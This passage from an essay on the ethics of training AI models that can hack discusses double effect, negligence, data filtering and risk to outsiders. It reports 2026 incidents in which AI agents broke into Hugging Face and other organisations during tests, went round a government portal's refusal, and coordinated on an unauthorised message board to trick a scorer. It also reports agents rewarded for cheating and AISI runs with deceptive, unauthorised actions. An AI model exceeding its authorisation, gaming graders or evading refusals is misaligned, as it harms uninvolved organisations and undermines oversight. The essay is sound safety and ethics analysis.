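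What a developer can foresee can also change from one training run to the next. After April 2026, Anthropic could foresee that a stronger successor would be able to hack. The company released that successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June, and Epoch AI found that the model improved modestly on cyber benchmarks.

### Double effect and the coding developer

The developer that trains for programming and expects hacking ability to follow is the most important of the three, because most leading AI companies are now in its position. Philosophers often approach cases like this with the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, causing a harm one foresees but does not intend can be permissible even where intending the same harm is not. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing the blast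 will kill some people who live nearby, while another bombs the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. According to the doctrine, the first pilot may be justified but the second is not.

A common version has four conditions:

1. The act is good or neutral, leaving aside its bad effect.
2. The agent intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
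4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one, and no less harmful way of getting it is available.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about war, added that the person acting must try to reduce the harm, even if doing so leaves her somewhat worse off.

The bad effect here is the attacks that people will carry out with the model, or that the model will carry out by itself. The ability alone is not the bad effect, because it harms no one until it is used. The good effect is everything that people gain from a model that programs well.

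Training a model consists of a great many calculations, which seems neutral enough to meet the first condition. On the independent view, however, training also exposes strangers to a risk they never accepted, and that may already make it wrong. Whether the developer meets the condition may therefore depend on whether we accept the independent view. This means we can't use the doctrine to decide whether training has moral weight of its own, because we need to answer that question before we can apply the doctrine.

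The second condition depends on what the developer wants. Suppose it had a free switch that removed only the model's hacking ability. A developer that would use the switch didn't intend the ability, but one that would keep the ability because security customers pay for it did, regardless of its training plan. Wanting the ability is different from wanting attacks, so a developer that keeps it to let banks test their own networks still meets the condition.

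The third condition is usually easy to meet. A programmer who uses the model to repair an accounting system benefits from the model's knowledge of code, and that benefit doesn't depend on anyone using the model to break into a hospital. A developer would fail the condition if it counted on a few real attacks to scare companies into improving their security, because the harm would then be the means to that improvement. Demonstrating the danger on a test network would avoid this problem.

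These results also apply to a developer that trains a model to hack in order to help defenders. It intends the ability, but it doesn't intend the attacks either. That distinction is harder to draw when the ability is very close to the harm. A chemist who designs a nerve gas for use in war can hardly say that she wanted it to be effective but not to kill. The distinction is more plausible for GPT-5.4-Cyber, since defenders use the same skills to find and repair flaws. So the second and third conditions mainly rule out developers that want attacks to happen, such as a criminal group, and they separate OpenAI's specialised model from its general ones much less sharply than one might expect.

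The verdict therefore depends mostly on the fourth condition, and whether training meets it depends on which alternatives we consider. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full-strength coding model would bring benefits worth 100 and expected harm of 30, while a version with much less hacking ability would bring benefits worth 90 and expected harm of 5. Compared with not training at all, the full model looks well justified, with a net value of 70. But the weaker version has a net value of 85, so if the developer could have made it, the full model fails the condition, even though its benefits are more than three times its harms. Whether the developer could have made it is a factual question, and the evidence on it comes below.

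Some philosophers think intentions shouldn't count in such judgments. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a pilot who wonders whether he may bomb a factory should look at the target and the people around it, not at his own motives. People with the derivative view will probably agree, though they can still use intention as evidence of what a developer will do next. A developer that wanted hacking ability is likely to preserve and extend it, whereas one that saw it as an unwelcome side effect has some reason to suppress it next time.

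### What "it emerged" can excuse

Someone can be at fault for a harm without intending it. A person is reckless if she knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. She is negligent if she doesn't notice such a risk but a reasonable person in her position would have. For example, a driver who speeds past a school is reckless if he knows the children are about to come out, and negligent if he has forgotten what time it is.

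A developer that says its model's hacking ability emerged has answered the charge that it deliberately trained the model to hack. It could still have been reckless, because it may have known that the ability was likely to emerge. It could also have been negligent, unless no reasonable developer would have foreseen the ability.

By the time of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute had already measured rapid growth in models' hacking ability, starting from models that could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trend at Anthropic. In 2025 the company measured how much money its models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The total was doubling every 1.1 months, a rate that would increase it about 1,900-fold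 in a year. Anthropic said at the time that it expected the growth to level off eventually, but for models since Claude Opus 4.5 the doubling time was only 0.7 months.

Simulated theft is a noisy measure because the updated test has only 12 contracts, and one that holds a lot of money can greatly change the total. Still, a company that had seen this chart couldn't reasonably assume that its next model would be no better at attacking software.

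The size of the jump was harder to foresee. ExploitGym, a later benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, gives a model two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded in the intended way on 15 of them and Mythos Preview on 157. Someone who had seen only scores near zero would have had little basis for predicting this increase.

But developers know why such scores can rise suddenly. A difficult exploit takes a series of steps that must all succeed. If a model gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time, it will complete the series in 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. If better programming raises its success on each step to 95%, the figure becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how steady progress on each step can make the overall score jump. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that an ability is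 far away.

Anthropic may have foreseen that a model would be able to hack, but not how well. English negligence law, roughly speaking, requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of damage, but not its full extent. The same standard seems reasonable here. A developer that could foresee some hacking ability should have been ready to test for it and contain it. Underestimating that ability might excuse safeguards that turned out too weak, but not a failure to prepare any.

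Once a checkpoint shows strong hacking ability, the developer can no longer claim to be surprised by it, and every further week of training is a decision made with that knowledge. Not having tested is no excuse, because a reasonable developer would have. Developers should also check what their training rewards in practice, since OpenAI found that its own had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their training environment.

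A warning doesn't always prevent surprise. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic had warned American officials, but that many senior ones kept insisting such a model would never exist and so were taken by surprise. He doesn't name them, so the claim is hard to check. If the claim is accurate, the officials' surprise was sincere, but it excuses very little because they had been warned.

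In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with Mythos Preview's abilities would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A company that trains a leading coding model after reading that prediction has little reason to be surprised when the model can hack. The company isn't necessarily reckless, because recklessness requires an *unjustified* risk and it may have good reasons for taking this one. But it has to give those reasons, and saying that the ability emerged in training doesn't count as one. A university group that trains a small coding model is in a different position, because the trend was for the most powerful models and is weak evidence about a small one.

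### Whether a developer could leave hacking out

Developers could reply that foreseeing the ability makes no difference if nobody can prevent it without making the model worse at programming. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument for this in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They think most of the danger comes from general reasoning and the ability to write code, not from memorised exploits. Many attacks start from working out how a system behaves and where it might fail. A model can still do this after a developer removes every example of an exploit from its training data, especially with obscure software that never appeared in the data. A model with access to tools can also look up whatever it lacks. And a filter has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker can profit from an occasional success.

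Carlini and colleagues' experience supports part of this. They report that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

However, two skills can improve together without being inseparable. According to Anthropic, people found Opus 4.6 useful for programming, and it could find and repair serious flaws, but it almost never managed to write an exploit unaided. For at least one generation of models, a developer could therefore have had most of the defensive benefit with little of the offensive skill. In Zhuo and colleagues' own results from February 2026, the best AI agents solved 78.8% of the tasks on a well-known benchmark of repairing ordinary software but only 12.5% on one that required attacks on known vulnerabilities. The two tests differ in difficulty, so this gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Mythos Preview's results two months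 later suggest that the gap may only have been a stage in the development of models that do both well.

The paper also proposes that developers keep offensive models in closed test networks and use what they learn to train "defensive-only agents". That seems to assume that developers can separate offensive from defensive skills after all. Perhaps the term means an agent that *won't* attack rather than one that can't, but Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that attackers can easily remove such restraints from any model they control.

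Anthropic has tried to reduce a commercial model's cyber capabilities more than its other capabilities. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reposted as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported clear progress in other areas, including a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises the model's documentation, put its cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6 and far below that of Mythos Preview.

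This is the most direct evidence that a developer can improve programming while holding hacking roughly steady, but it has two weaknesses. First, to know that the experiment caused the result, we'd need a second Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained the same way but without the experiment. The cyber scores might have stayed flat anyway, since they were close to zero on exploit writing to begin with. Second, Anthropic may have slowed the growth of the model's hacking skill, but it didn't remove that skill. In the smart-contract test, Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one particular contract.

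Researchers have run more careful experiments on removing abilities from models, mostly in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and it was hard to restore through further training. Filtering doesn't seem to work for toxic language or for a willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small number of documents but not for general behaviour.

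Hacking relies on both facts and general skill. The details of a particular vulnerability are precise facts, and filtering could probably keep them out of a model. Reading an unfamiliar program and noticing what its author failed to check is a general skill that a model could pick up from almost any discussion of bugs. If the researchers' explanation is right, filtering should remove the facts and leave most of the skill, which is roughly what Zhuo and colleagues predict.

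*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reviews attempts to remove abilities from finished models and concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (the product of pre-training) has it. If this holds for hacking, a developer can't wait to see how a model turns out before deciding whether it should be able to hack. The paper also notes that filtering out whole documents discards useful material along with the harmful. This would be a serious problem for code, because a page that explains an attack often explains the fix as well. Filtering out individual words or fragments should lose less of the useful material.

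Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced ability in the filtered subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. That would help, since the most dangerous models are large, but the largest model in the experiment had 1.8 billion parameters. Even the smaller MiST model has more than four times as many.

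A developer could instead confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model during training and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests several versions of this by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and measuring the damage to neighbouring subjects and to general knowledge. The damage varied widely. A model trained with an older method, Gradient Routing, ended up only about as good as a model trained with ordinary light filtering was a fifth of the way through its training. The paper's own method was better at removing biology while keeping other knowledge.

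Confining knowledge in this way also lets a developer produce two models, one with the ability, for trusted users, and one without it. This would make a wide release safer, but the developer would still have created the capability, and someone could steal the complete model.

None of these experiments tested hacking or measured any loss of ordinary programming ability, and public experiments that do both appear to be scarce. A good one would train two coding models that differ only in whether their training data includes security material, then compare how well each repairs and attacks software. Researchers could begin with small models, although the results might not carry over to large ones.

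MiST gives a hint about what such an experiment would find. Extra security documents raised one model's scores by 13 points, so its general training had left something out, and at least part of security expertise depends on specialised data. But the gain was smaller for the larger model, which might mean that powerful general models need such data less. The comparison is a little uneven, because the smaller model started as a base model, while the larger one had already been through later training.

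On this evidence, I don't expect filtering alone to produce a model that is excellent at programming but can't hack, though one that programs very well and is noticeably worse at hacking seems achievable.

The fourth condition of double effect asks whether a less harmful route existed. Developers have the data and computers to find out, and they benefit if everyone believes the ability to hack is unavoidable, so it's fair to ask them for evidence that they tried to avoid it. Developers of biological models have already chosen such routes. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

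### Responsibility among many people

A company doesn't have a single mind that intends or foresees things. Some staff choose documents for pre-training, others write tasks for reinforcement learning or keep the servers running, managers set targets, and a board approves the budget. Each of them might do something that is harmless on its own, such as adding a public code dataset to the training data, but together they produce a model that can take over a corporate network.

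Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, wrote about such cases in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016). As Happe and colleagues explain his view, actions that are neither good nor evil in themselves can together produce a good or evil outcome. Floridi assigns full responsibility for that outcome to everyone who causally contributed, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to make an exception. If ten people contributed, each is fully responsible, not one-tenth responsible. The idea draws on strict liability, the legal rule under which even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for damage from a defective product. Being responsible in this sense is different from deserving blame.

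This prevents a group from escaping responsibility by dividing the work into small enough pieces. Its weakness is that it treats the person who maintains the servers like the executive who ordered the training run until someone argues for an exception.

Happe and colleagues consider two conditions that people ordinarily have to meet before we blame them: they could reasonably have foreseen the result, and they had enough power to prevent it. In their example, a toolmaker builds an autonomous program for testing networks that relies on another company's AI model, and gives it the best safeguards available against attacking systems outside the agreed test. Later, the user switches to a different model, or the model's developer upgrades it. The new model gets around the safeguards, and nobody could reasonably have predicted that it would, or how.

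Happe and colleagues conclude that the toolmaker still contributed to the harm and may have some duties because of its role, but that the case for blaming it is weak, because blame would apply later knowledge to a time when nobody had it. This seems right if nobody could have foreseen the problem, but that assumption is much harder to make now. They also report that one existing tool, cochise, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when newer models arrived in late 2025. A toolmaker who knows this should expect its product to end up running a stronger model, even if it can't say how that model will defeat the safeguards.

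In this example, the toolmaker had no say in the upgrade, but the model's developer chose to train the new model, could test it beforehand and could have warned the people who build on it. The toolmaker's excuse therefore doesn't automatically apply to the developer. Users who delegate a task to an autonomous system also remain responsible for what it foreseeably does. According to the paper, that responsibility can never pass entirely to the toolmaker or the model's developer.

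The same two conditions help assign responsibility inside a company. An engineer who maintains the servers knows little about what the model is learning and can't do much about it. An engineer who adds exploit-writing tasks to the training knows what they teach. One who tests checkpoints may be the first person to learn that a model can break into a well-protected network. She probably can't stop the run, but she can report the result clearly to someone who can, and she would share the blame if she played it down. If her managers ignore her, whether she should refuse to continue depends on how serious the risk is.

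Managers have more power, and they decide who knows what. Suppose one team forecasts a large improvement in programming, and another knows from earlier models that hacking ability rises with programming skill, but they never share this information. Neither team has been especially careless, but the company has missed something that a reasonable developer would have noticed. The managers who organised the work should have brought the two facts together. Floridi's default is useful here because it requires the managers to explain why the failure wasn't theirs, instead of leaving outsiders to find the guilty individual.

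Directors have the power to stop a training run but usually know the least about it. Before they approve the funding, they can ask for a forecast of the model's hacking ability and an account of what the company has done to reduce that ability. Ignorance is a poor excuse for directors who chose not to ask. If they learn that strong hacking ability is likely and approve the run anyway, they have accepted that risk on behalf of everyone whose systems the model might attack, even if the budget mentions only programming.

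## Harm to outsiders before any release

Directors who approve a training run accept a risk for people who had no part in the decision. That fact is the basis of an argument that training needs its own justification:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk without their consent needs a justification.
2. Training and testing a model that can hack on its own exposes outsiders to a serious risk without their consent, and does so before anyone releases the model.
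3. A developer therefore owes a justification when it decides to train.

The conclusion implies that outsiders can have grounds for complaint before the company decides who may use the model. Training may still be permissible, because the developer may have an excellent justification. Activities like driving raise a problem for the claim about consent, even though it sounds obvious. The claim about training and testing was mostly speculation until 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had got into other people's systems.

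### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

Philosophers use the term risk imposition for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If it doesn't occur, it is hard to say what those people have lost. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff review the main answers in their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012). Two simple answers fail. An absolute right against risk would forbid anyone to light a stove in a block of flats. Counting only the total of expected gains and losses would let a company endanger a few people for the convenience of many, and owe those few nothing, as long as the total was positive.

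John Oberdiek, an American legal philosopher, offers an answer in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that doesn't depend on harm occurring. He thinks a person needs a range of acceptable options to live a life of her own, and that imposing a risk on her takes safe options away. If someone hides traps along a path, a walker who happens to miss them all has still lost the safe walk she thought she was taking. Similarly, if a developer is testing agents that could break into a hosting company, a research group that stores its data there may no longer have the safe option it believes it chose.

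Oberdiek's account is less convincing for very small risks. A one-in-a-million chance of a break-in hardly makes a safe option unsafe, especially for an organisation already at risk from ordinary criminals.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. Roughly, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This differs from weighing total harms against total benefits because the condition has to hold for everyone exposed, including a small clinic that bears the losses while large companies gain.

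### Why we don't ask permission to drive

People routinely impose risks on strangers without asking them. A commuter might hit a cyclist, and a software company might send its customers an update with an undiscovered flaw. If AI developers need a special justification for imposing risks, it seems everyone else does too.

On an account like Hansson's, everyday practices are usually justified already. A driver endangers a pedestrian, but on other days the pedestrian drives or takes a bus, and lorries bring her food. Drivers have to pass a test and obey speed limits, and insurers compensate people injured by drivers. Drivers don't need consent for each journey, because the people they endanger have good reason to accept the practice as a whole.

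Developers could claim that their work is a practice of this kind. Outsiders do benefit from AI models, and perhaps from the models' help in repairing security flaws. But developers impose most of the risk, since a clinic, for example, doesn't operate agents that might break into OpenAI. The clinic also has no part in setting the rules for a test and may never learn that one took place. Developers or governments could fix some of these defects, but until they do, the comparison with driving is a poor defence.

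Anyone who connects a computer to the internet knows that strangers will attack it, so one more source of attacks may add little to the danger. But expecting attacks doesn't mean agreeing to them, so a developer can't treat that expectation as permission to let a model practise on other people's computers.

The claim about consent therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers can't ask everyone with a computer to agree to each experiment and don't need to, but they should be able to show the people they endanger why those people should accept the practice.

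### Harm during training

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began reinforcement learning in May and June 2026 for several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents gained internet access and a way to contact one another, although OpenAI had provided neither for many of the exercises.

The first effects on outsiders came within days. OpenAI found that on 13 May an agent in a training experiment used a Hugging Face customer's access token to look for a file. A token works like a password, and someone had left this one exposed online. On 26 May, agents in a separate research project used six exposed tokens to create material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July break-in. The harm was slight, but the customers had not agreed to let an unfinished model use their accounts.

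In June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, this happened during a training exercise in which models answered questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the portal refused the agent's request, the agent got round the refusal. The files held aggregated statistics, and officials don't believe the agent reached anyone's personal medical information.

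OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. Some of the later delay may have been on the Australian side, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

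BOL News also calls the exercise an evaluation, so it is slightly uncertain whether the Medicare case happened during training or testing. Either way, the agent's task was to look up public spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. A developer that takes special care only during security tests would have missed this case.

The damage was also far less than human criminals have caused. Cyprus Mail lists earlier Australian breaches for comparison, including one in 2022 that exposed data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank. The agent took very little from the Medicare portal, so if the risk from training is serious, it is because of what such an agent could have reached.

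### The breach of Hugging Face

The worst known case happened during testing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

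According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Less than 13 hours after first getting in, they had administrative access across several groups of servers. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used the account of someone at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

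METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, almost all from one week. They did not examine how far the intrusion went, so the figures for damage rest on OpenAI's own account.

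The attack had no chance of improving the agents' scores, because it was meant to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Many agents were also working on problems that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can sometimes justify a risk by what it learns from a test, but it is hard to see what it gained by leaving agents for days on tasks they could not finish and had no good way to abandon.

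OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

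Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after the announcement.

OpenAI had no plan to release the main model, so even a perfect policy on customer access would not have protected Hugging Face. This is the clearest evidence that outsiders can face a serious risk before release.

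It is hard to blame the test alone and treat the decision to train as innocent, since a developer needs such a test only because it has trained a powerful model. Once the model exists, the developer has to measure what it can do, and OpenAI says it runs these tests to work out which safeguards a model needs. If safe training requires dangerous tests, the developer should count their risks among the risks of training before it starts.

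### Tests that were open to the internet

In the other cases, the agents mostly didn't have to break out of their test environments. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet.

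Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during a security test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta hasn't named the company or said what the model changed. It attributed the break-in to an error by Irregular, the testing firm that later evaluated GPT-6 Astra.

Irregular also ran the test in a separate case that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. The firm had invented a target for a capture-the-flag exercise, and the target's name happened to match a real website. The testers told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, and it broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data. It told OpenAI that models from other developers had been involved in related incidents in the same environment.

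A model that attacks a real website because it thinks the site is a practice target has done roughly what its testers asked. The Hugging Face agents had less of an excuse, if AI agents can have one, because some of them wrote that they were attacking a real company and were probably not authorised to do so. The difference hardly matters to the owners of the two targets, since neither had agreed to take part.

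The known cases are probably a small share of the total. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals are hard to interpret because OpenAI's review covers everything from unintended use of the internet to agents getting past access controls. The company still regards the Hugging Face incident as the most severe it has found.

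### Internal use and unauthorised access

None of these incidents clearly happened while staff were using a model for ordinary work. That may be partly luck, since an employee who asks an agent to repair the company's software may give it passwords and access to live systems, which a tester would try to withhold. On the other hand, ordinary work at OpenAI may have been better supervised than the hacking tests that led to the breach. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents before July, but those monitors weren't running on the tests.

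Unauthorised access is a different kind of risk because a person chooses to get hold of the model. In 2026, people whom Anthropic had not approved gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. Using a model without permission isn't an attack on anyone else's computer, and it is less serious than theft of the weights because the developer can still cut the intruder off. Still, Anthropic had refused to release the model generally because it feared misuse, and the intruders got around that restriction.

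Anthropic shares responsibility for what such intruders do with the model, but in a different way from harm done by its own tests, because the intruder makes her own choice and we would normally blame her first. Hugging Face had no outside criminal to blame, since the agents were OpenAI's and were running on OpenAI's computers in a test it had started.

### What 122 test runs can tell us

AISI, the UK government's testing institute, has provided one of the few figures for how often agents take unauthorised action. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents did so on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the other model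 in the tests.

The evaluation began on 25 July. AISI told the agents to attack three connected practice networks and gave them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous security requests. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

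*AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the actions included deception and attempts to plant malicious code. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that real people and organisations were among the targets. Other actions were milder. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside internet services. It also put attack material meant for the practice network in a place the public could have reached, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

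Customers don't usually tell an agent to hack a network, and they can't switch off the classifiers, so the 8% doesn't measure the chance that an AI agent will attack someone in everyday use. The sample is also small. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the test conditions could plausibly be between about 4% and 14%. The runs may not have been independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

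The 8% figure is more relevant to testing before release, since developers also switch off safeguards when they want to measure a model's full ability. But it is probably too high for that as well, because a developer would usually try to keep such a test off the internet. AISI's result does show that a routine evaluation can reach strangers even when a competent public body runs it with monitoring in place.

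### How small risks add up

Even if a developer's own tests are much safer, a small risk per run adds up over many runs. A run here means one attempt by a model at one task, and a whole training run contains a great many of them. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a breach, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, with a risk *p* per run and *n* runs, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

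| Risk per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

These probabilities are invented, but the numbers of runs are modest compared with the millions of attempts by its models that OpenAI reviewed after the Hugging Face breach. Over a million attempts, a one-in-a-million risk per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one breach. A developer that judges each experiment separately could therefore find every one acceptable and still be likely to harm somebody.

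Real runs aren't independent, because they share equipment. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a network is set up wrongly, and that if it is, all 1,000 runs on it lead to a breach. Each run still carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, and the expected number of breaches is still one. But the chance of any breach is 0.1%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent, and any failure produces 1,000 breaches at once. The events of 2026 looked more like this than like independent failures. One faulty environment at Irregular affected several developers, and the Hugging Face agents passed their discoveries to one another until hundreds had joined in.

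The risk to any single outsider may still be tiny. If 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of causing one breach, and the victim could equally be any of a million organisations, each faces a risk of less than one in a million. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, which makes any complaint trivial, or by what will happen to the eventual victim. A developer can't say who the victim will be, but it can expect that there will probably be one. We accept vaccines that very rarely cause serious injury because nearly everyone who takes the risk also gets the protection. Without a benefit of that sort, the victim of a breach has little reason to accept the harm just because it could have happened to anyone.

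### Whether containment was the real fault

The hardest reply to answer is that these were failures of containment, and that training itself wronged nobody. If a laboratory lets a virus escape through a broken seal, we blame the people responsible for the seal without concluding that nobody should study viruses. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, takes roughly this position, arguing that instructions and safety guardrails can't make up for weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure.

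A correctly configured network would have prevented the Meta case and the website break-in during Irregular's test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it supplies with its public products can cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. None of these measures would have required OpenAI to give up training the model.

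But OpenAI's own findings make it hard to blame containment alone. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its reviews also showed that agents increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during training, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke through to the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed to the July attack.

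According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model didn't do what its developers intended) as of security. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had suspected in early August that training was the key to what went wrong. He was at least partly right, because although the break-in happened during a test, the behaviour behind it had appeared in training two months earlier.

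Treating the containment and the model as separate causes is also a problem, because the same faulty network would have been harmless with a model that couldn't hack. A given set of barriers becomes less reliable as models get better at finding ways through them, and a model, unlike a virus in a laboratory, can search for faults in its containment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

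Anyone who blames containment therefore has to accept that a developer shouldn't start training until it has containment strong enough for the model it expects to produce, with some margin for surprise. That is a condition on the decision to train, so the objection supports the conclusion that training needs a justification.

Those who blame training for the harm have to concede that nothing that happened in 2026 shows it is wrong to train a model that can hack if the developer contains it well. Several of the breaches came from elementary mistakes. The agents' habit of cheating is also separate from their ability to hack, so a developer might be able to remove the habit and keep the ability. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its rules after July, and if such changes work, outsiders will have a weaker complaint.

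Outsiders will continue to bear some risk from models they didn't ask for, because no barrier is perfect and the number of runs keeps growing. On Hansson's test, that risk is acceptable only if they are better off under the whole arrangement. The main benefit developers offer them is better defence against other attackers.

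## The argument that defenders need the capability

Better defence is also the main reason anyone gives for training a model to hack on purpose. Zhuo and colleagues, whose doubts about filtering out hacking ability came up earlier, published the fullest version of the argument in February 2026. It has four premises:

1. AI agents will carry out cyberattacks on a large scale.
2. Safeguards on AI models will not prevent this.
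3. Defenders can prepare only by building agents that attack, since these show how a real attack would unfold.
4. Developers can confine such agents to controlled environments and turn what they learn into purely defensive tools.

One paper concludes that developers should teach AI agents to hack. Its argument is about training, whereas most arguments about defenders are about access. The paper describes the offensive agents of early 2026 as general models following workflows written by experts, and it calls for agents that learn to attack through reinforcement learning on practice networks. Hacking suits this kind of training because a grader can easily tell whether an exploit worked.

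### Whether AI-driven attacks are coming

A tailored break-in has usually taken skilled people a long time, so attackers concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands of people. A small firm with unusual software was rarely worth the trouble. Zhuo and colleagues think that AI agents remove this protection because each attempt costs so little. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $2 and one in 200 succeeds. Ten thousand attempts then cost $20,000 and produce 50 victims. Even though 99.5% of the attempts fail, the attacker makes a profit if the average victim can be extorted for more than $400.

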